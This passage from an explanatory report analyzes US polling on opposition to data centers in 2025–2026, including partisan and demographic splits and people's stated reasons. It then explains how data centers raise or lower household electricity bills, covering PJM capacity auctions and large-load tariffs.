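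Most of that rise came between February and May. The increase since May is four points, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce if the May sample was as large as the August one. The share who would strongly oppose a data center also rose, from 55% in May to 61% in August, while the share who would strongly support one fell from 13% to 4% over the year, according to NationofChange.

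Reported shifts in this series range from 33 to 49 points because they measure different things. Opposition rose by 33 points over the full year. Gizmodo's 49-point figure covers only the nine months to May and measures the fall in net support, which is support minus opposition. Net support was +1 in August 2025 (43 − 42), so a 49-point fall would bring it to −48. With 71% opposed, that implies about 23% were still in favor.

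Change Research's surveys go back further, to March 2025. Between then and April 2026, support for building data centers in the respondent's local area fell from 51% to about 25%. Local and national opposition each rose by 39 points over the same period.

Other series show smaller changes. Rasmussen Reports found local opposition of 52% in July and 57% in November, an increase only slightly larger than its sampling error of about four points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) recorded a 12-point rise over four months, to 61%. In the Economist/YouGov series, the share calling new data centers bad for the country went from 48% (quoted in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*) to 51% in August. That change could easily be chance, since a single survey in the series had a margin of error of 3.5 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

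Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports that 63% of voters oppose data centers in or near their community, up 21 points from an earlier survey with the same question. In *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, Kennedy (2026) reports that 54% of Americans considered data centers mostly bad for the environment in August, up from 39% in January.

### Why the polls don't form a single line

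Combining these results in one chart by date would show changes in opinion that never happened. Public opposition would appear to fall sharply just before the midterm elections, from 75% in Heatmap's August poll to 72% in ABC News's October poll and 50% in Politico's, and then recover slightly to 57% in Rasmussen's November poll. But Politico's own series was at its highest level in October, and Rasmussen's had risen since July.

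Combining results from different pollsters can suggest a change in opinion that did not happen, even when the pollsters are closely related. Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's surveys, is the research arm of Change Research. In December 2025, Change Research found that 64% of registered voters opposed data center construction on property near their home. Heatmap found 52% opposed to a data center near where they lived in February 2026, and Change Research found 73% to 74% opposed to nearby construction in April. Read as one series, these results show opposition falling 12 points and then rising more than 20, although it only rises within each pollster's own series. "Property near your home" may sound closer than "near where you live", and the two surveys recruited people differently.

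The two polls also cover different populations. Quinnipiac University interviewed adults, including those who can't or don't vote, while Rasmussen Reports interviewed only likely voters. A trend line between the two polls would mix any change in opinion with the difference between those groups. Weighting can't remove that difference, because each pollster weights its sample to match its own target population.

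## Who opposes data centers and why

Most Americans oppose a data center in their area, so opponents look much like the country as a whole. In March 2026, Gallup found majority opposition in every major demographic group, as Jones reported. The groups differ mainly in how large the majority is and how strongly people feel.

### Political party

Democrats were the most opposed in each of these surveys about a local data center:

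| Survey in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, March | 75% | 74% | 63% |
| Texas Politics Project, June (Texas only) | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 69% | 53% | 54% |

The first row adds the "strongly" and "somewhat" opposed in Gallup's topline (2026). The Texas results come from Henson's *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (2026). The last row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens. Overall, 61% were opposed, up from 49% in February and March.

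Independents sided with Democrats in Gallup's survey and with Republicans in Annenberg's. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data center, an option Gallup didn't offer. Independents may have chosen it more often than other respondents did.

Many MAGA supporters also oppose having a data center near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes October CNBC figures in which 40% opposed one within 10 miles and 29% supported it. In the ABC News poll, 53% of MAGA Republicans supported building data centers in the country.

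Opposition to data centers is rising in both parties, but faster among Democrats. In Politico's survey, opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 33% in January to 53% in July among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Among Trump voters it rose from 26% to 33%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026), so the gap between the two groups grew from 7 points to 20.

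Change Research found that the partisan gap hardly changed between December and April, as support for building data centers nationally fell from 56% to about 50% among Republicans and from 33% to about 24% among Democrats. Much of the divergence in Politico's survey may therefore date from after April, when the midterm campaigns were getting under way.

### Age, sex and place

In Annenberg's survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed a local data center, compared with 57% of those 65 or older. The October ABC News poll also found more opposition among younger adults, but some earlier surveys did not. Gallup, for example, found no meaningful difference by age in March.

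In April, the polling firm Global Strategy Group found the reverse in a survey for Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that seniors viewed data centers unfavorably by a five-point margin, while young men viewed them favorably by 15 points. Young people may have turned against data centers over the summer, but the surveys asked different questions of different populations.

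Women oppose data centers more than men do. In Gallup's survey, 76% of women and 68% of men opposed a local data center, and 55% of women and 43% of men were strongly opposed. Gallup asked the same people a parallel question about a nuclear power plant, and the gap was much larger, with 67% of women and 38% of men opposed. Overall, 71% opposed a data center and 53% opposed a nuclear plant, and men account for about three-quarters of that difference.

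Henson found that 52% of Republican men in Texas supported a data center in their community, while 50% of Republican women opposed one.

Gallup found opposition of 76% in the Midwest and 75% in the South, where companies plan to build most new data centers. Opposition was 68% in the East and 63% in the West. If about 200 people answered in each region, the margin of sampling error for the difference between two regions would be about nine points, and only the differences between the West and the Midwest and between the West and the South would exceed it.

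Polls differ on whether rural residents oppose data centers more than urban residents do. Gallup found no meaningful difference between the two groups. In Texas, 62% of rural and 60% of suburban voters opposed a local data center, compared with 45% of urban voters. Texas has 170 planned data centers, more than any other state except Virginia, and Henson found that rural Texans had heard more about the subject than other Texans.

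### Living near a data center

About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and another 4% live that close to a planned one. Seets and Radde found that these residents and other Americans have similar views of data centers' effects.

Living beside a huge campus may still make a difference. Most operating data centers are in urban areas, so living within five miles of one mostly means living in a city. Many are ordinary-looking buildings, and many people who live near one probably don't know it is there. In a May survey by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, only 23% of respondents thought a data center might be near their home, including 8% who were sure, according to Fortune (2026).

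Global Strategy Group grouped voters by whether their county had data centers or disputes over them, which is more informative than distance alone. Voters in counties with existing or upcoming data centers resembled voters overall, of whom 39% viewed data centers favorably and 35% unfavorably. In rural counties where residents had fought over a data center, 34% viewed them favorably and 46% unfavorably. The firm interviewed extra people in those rural counties, for a total of 272, so the difference is probably not due to sampling error alone.

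A dispute may turn residents against data centers by exposing them to arguments they hadn't heard. But disputes are also more likely to start where many residents already object. Surveys of the same county before and after a proposal could separate the two explanations.

The Milltown survey is also the source of a widely repeated claim that opponents rarely live near a data center. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home. Fortune gives the same figure for Americans as a whole. If both are right, opponents are as likely as anyone else to know of a data center nearby. If one outlet confused the two groups, there may be no figure for opponents. Either way, the 8% does not show that opponents live unusually far from data centers.

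### The reasons people give

Gallup ran a separate web survey in April, a month after the telephone survey that found 71% opposed, and asked people to explain their views in their own words.

Half of opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Quality of life came next, at 22% in the figures Semafor published, a category that covers traffic, population growth and a preference for other uses of the land. About one in five mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills or taxpayer money, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. These shares total more than 100%, so some people must have given more than one reason. Most of the remaining answers were about AI.

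Supporters were more united. Two-thirds named economic benefits, with 55% mentioning jobs and 13% tax revenue. Only small shares mentioned benefits from AI itself.

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed about 3,200 adults in June and found that "water" and "power" were the most common words among both Democratic and Republican opponents of data centers. Democrats used "environment" much more often than Republicans did.

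Electricity bills rank higher when pollsters supply a list. When Global Strategy Group asked voters to choose their three biggest concerns, higher utility costs led with 38%, followed by strain on the local water supply with 27%. People may recognize higher bills as a problem without thinking of them first. "Energy" in Gallup's answers may also refer partly to cost.

National surveys may miss complaints about how companies and officials handle a proposal. Gallup, for example, asked about a hypothetical data center, so respondents had no secret negotiations to object to. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) analyzed 798 Reddit posts about data centers, together with their comments. A language model classified each post as for, against or neutral, and software grouped the arguments against. Resource use accounted for 43% of these arguments, but disputed siting decisions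 and secrecy made up 34%.

Reddit users aren't representative of Americans, and the researchers' method may exaggerate the role of resource concerns in opposition. They counted any post expressing concern about water, electricity, costs or health as opposed, even if its author didn't want to stop construction.

Pew Research Center asked whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for five areas. The table takes its January results and party figures from Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (2026) and its August results from Kennedy's *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (2026). The figures for each party include independents who lean toward it.

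| Effect on | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, August | Mostly good, January | Not sure, January | Mostly bad, Democrats, January | Mostly bad, Republicans, January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 4% | 17% | 50% | 31% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 6% | 21% | 44% | 33% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 6% | 22% | 37% | 24% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 25% | 17% | 18% | 12% |
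| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 15% | 10% |

Some of the rise may reflect more people hearing about data centers. In January, Pew Research Center asked these questions only of the 75% of adults who had heard at least a little about data centers. Of that group, 53% thought data centers were bad for the environment and 50% thought they were bad for home energy costs. The August figures for all adults are almost the same. If Pew used the same rule again, and nearly everyone had heard of data centers by August, opinion among those who had heard of them may have stayed about the same on both questions.

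Greater awareness can't fully explain why more adults now think data centers worsen the quality of life nearby. In January, 40% of people who had heard of data centers thought so. By August, 49% of all adults did, so opinion must also have become more negative.

Concern about AI's environmental impact has also grown. In 2025, 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned, according to AP-NORC's *Americans Express Higher Levels of Concern Over AI's Environmental Impact* (2025). A year later, 53% were, according to a survey described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In the 2025 survey, Republicans and Democrats differed less on AI than on the other industries, which included air travel and meat production. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* puts the partisan gap on AI at 13 points.

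### What predicts opposition

The reasons people give for opposing data centers may not be the ones that best distinguish opponents from supporters. If nearly everyone expects higher electricity bills, that belief is a weak predictor of opposition, even if opponents sincerely cite it.

In Gallup's March survey, opposition to a local data center varied more with worry about the environment than with worry about energy. Of adults who worried about the quality of the environment, 78% were opposed, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Of adults who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who didn't.

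In November 2025, Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility in their area would affect quality of life, pollution, electricity prices, long-term employment and economic growth. He also asked their opinion of having a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory or an e-commerce warehouse nearby. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes the survey.

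Ansolabehere scored the answers about each facility from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support. Data centers scored 0.51, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.61 for warehouses, 0.57 for car factories and 0.37 for petrochemical plants. Opinion of data centers has since become much worse.

People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. But someone who expects higher prices may also expect more pollution and a less pleasant neighborhood, and any of these could be the real objection. Ansolabehere therefore used a statistical model that, in effect, compares people who agree about the other four effects but disagree about prices. In that comparison, the gap was about half as large, roughly 18 points.

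In that model, expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) had earlier reported a smaller gap, with quality of life twice as important as electricity prices.

The result is weaker evidence about people's motives than it seems. "Quality of life" is broad enough to include noise, pollution and the cost of living. Someone who fears higher bills may say that life would get worse, and part of the effect of that fear would then appear in the model as an effect of quality of life. Opposition may also lead to the answer, because a person who dislikes data centers for any reason is likely to say that one would make the area a worse place to live.

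The price comparison also depends on very few people. Only 8% expected a data center to lower electricity prices, which is about 80 respondents.

A correlation like this can help predict who will oppose a project, but it can't show that easing a particular worry would change anyone's mind. Ansolabehere would need an experiment for that, such as telling a random half of respondents that their bills would not rise and comparing their support with the other half's.

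### How firm these opinions are

In Gallup's survey, 48% of adults strongly opposed a local data center and 7% strongly favored one. In the summer, Annenberg found 44% strongly opposed.

CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that most Americans feel they don't know a lot about data centers, and that this adds to their unease. In January, only 25% of adults told Pew they had heard a lot about them. The table of expected effects also shows that many people are unsure what effects data centers will have, especially on tax revenue.

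More information may not reduce the opposition. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* (2026) found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People who already dislike data centers may follow the subject more closely, so this doesn't prove that information causes opposition. But CBS News found that people tended not to favor a local data center however much they felt they knew.

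Some answers are inconsistent. Caltech researchers found that some respondents didn't realize that a national, state or county ban would prevent a data center in their own county.

Opposition also shrinks when people can choose stricter rules. In a July survey for the advocacy group ARI, Morning Consult gave 2,202 registered voters three views of data centers to choose from. According to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 42% said data centers bring benefits but need stronger rules, including disclosure of their energy use. Another 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction, 14% said communities should support it, and 15% weren't sure. Annenberg found that 61% opposed a local data center in the same month, so many opponents would probably accept one under stricter rules.

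Milltown's survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 49% of respondents supported a moratorium, a temporary ban on building new data centers, while only 34% opposed a data center near their home. At least 15% therefore wanted a pause without opposing a data center nearby. They may object to the speed of construction or the lack of rules.

### Is the opposition about AI or about the buildings?

Many who study these surveys think data centers have become a stand-in for AI and the companies that make it. Milltown found that attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did, according to RCPmag (2026). Milltown advises leading AI companies, and its survey found unusually high support for local data centers, at 38%. Knowing about a nearby data center is also a poor measure of living near one, because so few people know of any nearby.

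Other surveys find a similar link between opinions of AI and support for data centers. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, people with a favorable view of AI supported a data center in their community by 52% to 21%. The National Security Institute's experiment comparing data centers with other facilities also supports this.

The purpose of a data center matters most to Democrats. In ITIF's August survey, people planning to vote Democratic supported more data centers for online banking and video streaming by 41% to 27%, but opposed those for training AI by 41% to 29%. Republican voters supported both kinds, with 54% in favor of those for banking and streaming and 46% in favor of those for AI.

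The timing of the rise is harder to explain by attitudes toward AI. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between early spring and summer, while opinions of AI didn't change significantly. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, so a general turn against AI can't have caused the increase. People who already disliked AI may still have contributed to it if they only learned during those months that a nearby data center was for AI.

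Annenberg also found that frequent AI users were nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60%) as people who never used AI (64%). The two groups differed more on AI itself, which 29% of frequent users and 54% of nonusers expected to harm the country.

This is only weak evidence against the AI explanation. Suppose people who are pessimistic about AI are 30 points more likely to oppose a data center. The share of pessimists is 25 points higher among nonusers than among users, so nonusers' opposition should be 7.5 points higher (0.25 × 30). The actual difference was four points, with a margin of sampling error of about seven points. The result rules out a very strong link between AI pessimism and opposition, but it fits a moderate one well.

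Some surveys test whether people change their minds when the terms of a project change. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that opposition to a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the project came with AI safety rules, which would do nothing about noise or water. Global Strategy Group instead changed the power supply, which has little to do with whether AI is good for society. Opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by nine points, but supporters led by 31 points when the data center used clean energy instead of fossil fuels.

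Both organizations tested policies that they or their clients promote. Almost any attractive condition might raise support, so neither result shows which objection matters more. Together, the results suggest that many people care about both objections.

The two explanations can also work together. People who expect AI to improve medicine or create jobs have a reason to put up with a noisy building or a higher electricity bill, but those who expect little good from AI see only the drawbacks. They may well cite water or electricity when asked why they oppose data centers, even though they would accept those drawbacks if they had a better opinion of AI.

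## How a data center can raise or lower household electricity bills

Many Americans expect data centers to raise their electricity bills. Utilities must spend more to serve a data center, but it also buys a lot of power, which helps pay for the grid everyone shares. Other customers' bills rise if serving the data center costs more than it pays, and fall if it costs less.

### How the costs reach a household

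Part of a household bill pays for generating electricity. Most of the rest pays for carrying it, first over high-voltage transmission lines and then over local wires.

A data center campus that draws several hundred megawatts usually needs its own substation and may need new transmission lines. The developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its site, but the utility may also have to strengthen distant lines. Because other customers also use those lines, utilities often spread the cost over everyone in their area. In July 2026, ratepayer advocates from five states complained that a new order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) didn't address who pays for such upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

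A data center may also need new power plants. In states where utilities own their plants, the state commission lets them recover the cost from customers over several decades. If the data center closes much sooner, the remaining customers would still be paying for a plant they may not need.

Elsewhere, independent companies own most of the power plants and sell electricity in a regional market. When demand exceeds what the cheaper plants can produce, more expensive ones run too, and every buyer pays the higher price. Household bills can therefore rise even if households use no more electricity and no utility has built anything for a data center.

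Bills can also fall, because many of a utility's costs are fixed. A power line costs about the same to own whether it runs at half capacity or full capacity. If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer pays part of those fixed costs and adds little new cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1,000 million a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). It must charge an average of 10 cents per kWh to recover them. A data center then opens and buys another 2 billion kWh, which brings sales to 12 billion. The new average depends on how much the utility has to spend to serve it:

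| Cost the data center adds | Total fixed cost | Average per kWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $1,100 million | 9.2 cents |
| $200 million | $1,200 million | 10.0 cents |
| $300 million | $1,300 million | 10.8 cents |

At $200 million, the data center costs 10 cents for each kWh it buys, which is what everyone was already paying, so the average stays the same. The average falls if the cost is lower and rises if it is higher. A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $83 less in the first row and $83 more in the last.

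These savings and losses assume that everyone pays the average rate, but utilities charge different kinds of customers different rates. Suppose the data center in the first row negotiates a price of 4 cents per kWh. It pays $80 million, which is less than the $100 million it costs to serve. The other customers must cover the remaining $1,020 million, so their rate rises to 10.2 cents even though the overall average falls to 9.2 cents. If the data center in the last row paid the full $300 million in costs it caused, everyone else would still pay 10 cents.

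The example also assumes that the data center is built. If the utility spends $100 million to prepare for it and the developer then drops the project, the original customers pay $1,100 million for the same 10 billion kWh, or 11 cents per kWh, a higher price than in any row of the table.

The example also omits changes in fuel and market prices. It counts only what the utility spends to serve the data center, but in a regional market one customer's demand can change the price everyone else pays for power.

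### The capacity market in the PJM region

The clearest case of such a price increase is in PJM, the country's largest power market. PJM serves 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Northern Virginia's data centers.

PJM's markets pay power plants for the electricity they produce and, through a capacity market, for being available when demand peaks. Some plants run only on the hottest and coldest days of the year and might not stay in business on electricity sales alone.

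PJM forecasts the highest demand for a future year, adds a reserve and holds an auction. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and so do large customers willing to cut their use in an emergency. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Everyone it accepts normally receives the same price, which is set where supply meets the amount PJM wants to buy. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

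A fairly small increase in demand can be expensive because all customers pay the higher price it causes. In a hypothetical market that needs 100 MW at $100 per MW per day, customers pay $10,000 a day. If a data center adds 10 MW of demand and the price needed to attract enough supply doubles to $200, the data center pays $2,000 a day for its own 10 MW, and everyone else's bill rises to $20,000 a day.

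On July 14, PJM (2026) announced the results of its latest auction, which covers June 2028 to May 2029. PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per MW per day, for a total of $16.4 billion (138,318 × $325 × 365). The price for the year starting in June 2024 was $28.92 per MW per day.

The table combines prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It compares each auction's cost with what it would have been without existing and expected data centers.

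| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Total charges | Part due to data centers | Data-center demand in the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 21,470 MW |

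Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centers. In the latest auction, the share was 38%.

The estimated cost of data centers fell even as their demand nearly tripled because a price cap, which PJM agreed with the region's governors and federal regulators, has applied to the last three auctions. Prices reached the cap each time, so extra demand could not raise them further. Meanwhile, the market total without data centers would have risen from about $5.4 billion in the first of the four auctions to $10.1 billion in the latest. PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap and got a total of $29.7 billion. On that basis, data centers would have added nearly $20 billion, although PJM warns that plant owners might have made different offers without the cap.

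Data centers pay part of the $6.3 billion, because they buy capacity too. They account for 13% of the forecast peak of about 166,000 MW implied by PJM's figures. If they pay 13% of the charges, or $2.1 billion, other customers pay $14.3 billion. Those customers would have paid $10.1 billion without data centers, so their increase is about $4.2 billion. This rough estimate assumes that every expected data center opens, and it ignores that some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts, which protect their customers from the auction price.

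PJM's high prices have so far attracted few new power plants. Only 525 MW of the capacity in the latest auction came from new or expanded plants, and PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard. The auction took place about 23 months before the capacity year starts, instead of the usual three years or more, leaving too little time to build a large plant. It also guarantees a price for only one year. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM itself has concluded that this design can't secure enough supply.

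### What PJM's prices mean for a monthly bill

The latest auction won't affect bills until June 2028. Customers are now paying the price for the 2026 auction year, $329.17 per megawatt-day. Prices for the following two years are almost the same, so the capacity part of their bills should stay roughly level until mid-2029. A household that draws 2 kilowatts when regional demand peaks now accounts for about $20 a month in capacity charges, up from less than $2 before June 2025.

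From January to July 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or about one cent per kWh, to the wholesale price of power through the capacity market, according to Monitoring Analytics figures in the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay roughly $9.40 more a month if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The actual increase varies because the effect on retail bills depends on utilities and state commissions, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Cost*.

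Data centers are only part of the reason power has become more expensive in the region. In the first half of 2026, a megawatt-hour cost $114.50 wholesale, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Capacity accounted for $13.22 of that increase and the electricity itself for $23.47. Much of the rise in the price of electricity came from January, when it averaged $155 per megawatt-hour, more than three times its price in any month from March to June. Data centers probably raised the price of electricity too, but Monitoring Analytics didn't include that effect, or the cost of new transmission lines, in its estimate.

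*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that the design of PJM's capacity auction, rather than data centers, is the main reason bills rose. It reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimates that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research to the data-center industry. Their estimate can overlap with the market monitor's, because a poorly designed auction would increase the amount that other customers pay when data centers add demand.

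Even without data centers, prices would not have stayed at $28.92 forever. RTO Insider, another trade publication, quotes the monitor as saying that supply might eventually have become tight anyway, but slowly enough for companies to respond.

### Paying for data centers that don't exist

Most of the estimated cost comes from data centers that had not opened when PJM held its auctions. For the December 2025 auction, they accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that Monitoring Analytics attributed to all data centers, according to Utility Dive.

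PJM bases its demand forecasts on what utilities expect, and utilities base their expectations partly on developers' requests for power. A developer looking for the fastest connection may ask several utilities for power and build only one data center. If the forecast counts all of those requests, customers pay to reserve capacity for data centers that no one plans to build.

PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to make up the shortage from its July auction. After utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to an analysts' estimate in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Much of the shortage may never have been real, but the July auction had already set its price using the higher forecast.

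### Evidence that growing demand lowered rates

Outside PJM's recent auctions, the evidence looks much more favorable to data centers. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared electricity demand with average retail prices in each state from 2019 to 2024. It found that inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where demand shrank.

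In North Dakota, electricity demand grew by almost 40% and the average price fell by about 3 cents per kWh after inflation. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, demand grew by 14% and the price fell by about 1 cent. California used slightly less electricity, and its price rose by more than 6 cents.

Prices differ between states for many reasons, including fuel costs, wildfires and state energy policies, so the researchers also used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of demand while holding other measured influences constant. The link between growing demand and lower prices was among the most stable results, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

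Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) adds that having many data centers in a state doesn't seem to change the finding. It suggests the finding holds because utilities' costs in those years grew mostly from transmission lines and local wires, while new power supplies were relatively cheap. Extra customers helped pay for the wires and cost little to serve, as in the first row of the worked example.

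A regression can't fully separate cause from effect here. Companies that use a lot of electricity look for places where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand. High prices can also reduce demand, for instance by encouraging people to install solar panels.

The statewide average price can also fall without anyone's bill falling. If existing customers in the worked example keep paying 10 cents and the data center pays 7 cents, the average drops to 9.5 cents but households save nothing. The study's results are therefore consistent with a benefit for households but don't establish its size.

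More recent figures are less favorable. Average US rates rose 2.6% after inflation between 2024 and 2025, according to the laboratory's 2026 update, as reported by Utility Dive. That one year accounts for nearly all of the increase since 2019, which totals about 3% after inflation. Before inflation, residential rates have risen 33% since 2019, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones. This gap doesn't prove that households subsidize data centers, which usually count as commercial or industrial customers, because homes need more local wiring per kWh and the cost of that wiring has grown quickly.

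### Evidence that other customers paid

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favors renewable energy, looked at individual projects instead of average prices. In 2025 it identified the transmission projects that utilities in seven PJM states had planned in 2024 to connect data centers. It found that ratepayers in general would pay more than $4 billion of the cost, Utility Dive reported in October 2025.

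The method identifies costs that an average would hide, but it leaves out what data centers pay. Once they open, data centers pay monthly transmission charges, which over the years may cover some or all of the $4 billion. The analysis shows that other customers share the cost and bear the risk if a data center fails, but finding out whether those customers lose money overall would require subtracting the data centers' payments.

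Monitoring Analytics' estimate for the capacity market is stronger evidence of a net cost because it compares the whole market with and without data centers. The estimate relies on a simulation, but even with a large error, the cost would still be billions of dollars.

These findings are consistent with the study of state prices, mainly because they cover different periods. Wiser and colleagues' data end in 2024, when PJM still had plenty of capacity at a very low price. The price didn't jump until June 2025. Virginia's average price could fall through 2024 as its data centers shared the cost of the grid, and its customers could then face much higher capacity charges as regional demand outgrew supply. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle slides cite PJM as an example of why past results may not continue.

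The effect on bills also depends on location. A utility that has spare plants, or can add cheap power quickly, may still be able to serve a data center for less than its average cost. North Dakota's experience is a poor guide to New Jersey, where customers pay for growth in Virginia and Ohio through a shared market but get none of the tax revenue.

### Large-load tariffs

The special terms in a large-load tariff mainly protect other customers if a data center uses less power than it requested or leaves before the utility has recovered its costs.

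Under a minimum payment, the data center pays for a fixed share of the capacity it reserved even if it uses much less. A long contract keeps those payments going for a decade or more. A developer that leaves early owes an exit fee, and the utility may ask for collateral so that it can still collect if the developer goes bankrupt. These terms also discourage developers from reserving power for projects they don't expect to build.

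One of the best-known examples is in Ohio, where the Public Utilities Commission approved a tariff in July 2025 for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the fast-growing data-center market around Columbus. It requires new data centers larger than 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A data center that reserves 100 MW and draws only 40 MW still pays as if it drew 85 MW. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full use. Developers must also prove that they can afford the commitment, and they owe a fee if they cancel.

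After the tariff took effect, the data-center requests AEP Ohio was considering dropped from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Developers had evidently been less sure of many projects than their requests suggested. Some may have moved to other utilities or decided to build their own gas plants. Either way, AEP Ohio no longer has to plan for that demand. The drop is evidence that the tariff removed speculative requests, but not that it lowered anyone's bill. Measuring the effect on bills would require several years of rate data and a comparison with similar utilities that have no such tariff.

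Even if developers fulfill their contracts, the tariff only partly protects other customers. Transmission lines can last 40 years or more, so other customers may still owe part of the cost when a 12-year contract ends. AEP Ohio also mainly delivers electricity from other suppliers, who buy capacity through PJM. The tariff can make data centers pay for the lines AEP Ohio builds for them, but it can't prevent their demand from raising the capacity price for every household in the region.

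### Separating data centers from the regional market

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, wants PJM to take data centers out of its main capacity auction. Under his proposal, described in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), data centers would first try to contract for their own power plants. PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that couldn't. Data centers would pay the high price of new supply, while households would pay a price based on demand from customers other than data centers. Bowring argues that technology companies can't keep their promise to protect consumers under PJM's current rules, because a single auction sets the same price for everyone.

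Regulators agree with part of this. FERC approved only some of PJM's plan for its special purchase of power because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). PJM delayed the purchase, which had been planned to begin on September 30. In October, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the plants and other infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

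PJM's next regular auction, for the year beginning in June 2029, is due in December 2026. In November, Monitoring Analytics and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone it until the forecast no longer includes data centers, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

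## What is known about water, noise, land, jobs and tax revenue

Data centers can raise electricity prices for households hundreds of miles away. Most of their other effects are local and vary much more from site to site.

### Water

Air or liquid carries heat away from a data center's servers. The building then releases the heat outdoors, either by evaporating water (evaporative cooling) or by using large fans to blow air over pipes, as in a car radiator (dry cooling).

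Companies often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, in which the liquid that cools the servers circulates through sealed pipes. The term describes only the indoor stage of cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center under construction in Indiana that has a closed loop. Its owner has still secured 8 million gallons of water a day from the local system, because the outdoor stage will evaporate water in the hottest weather.

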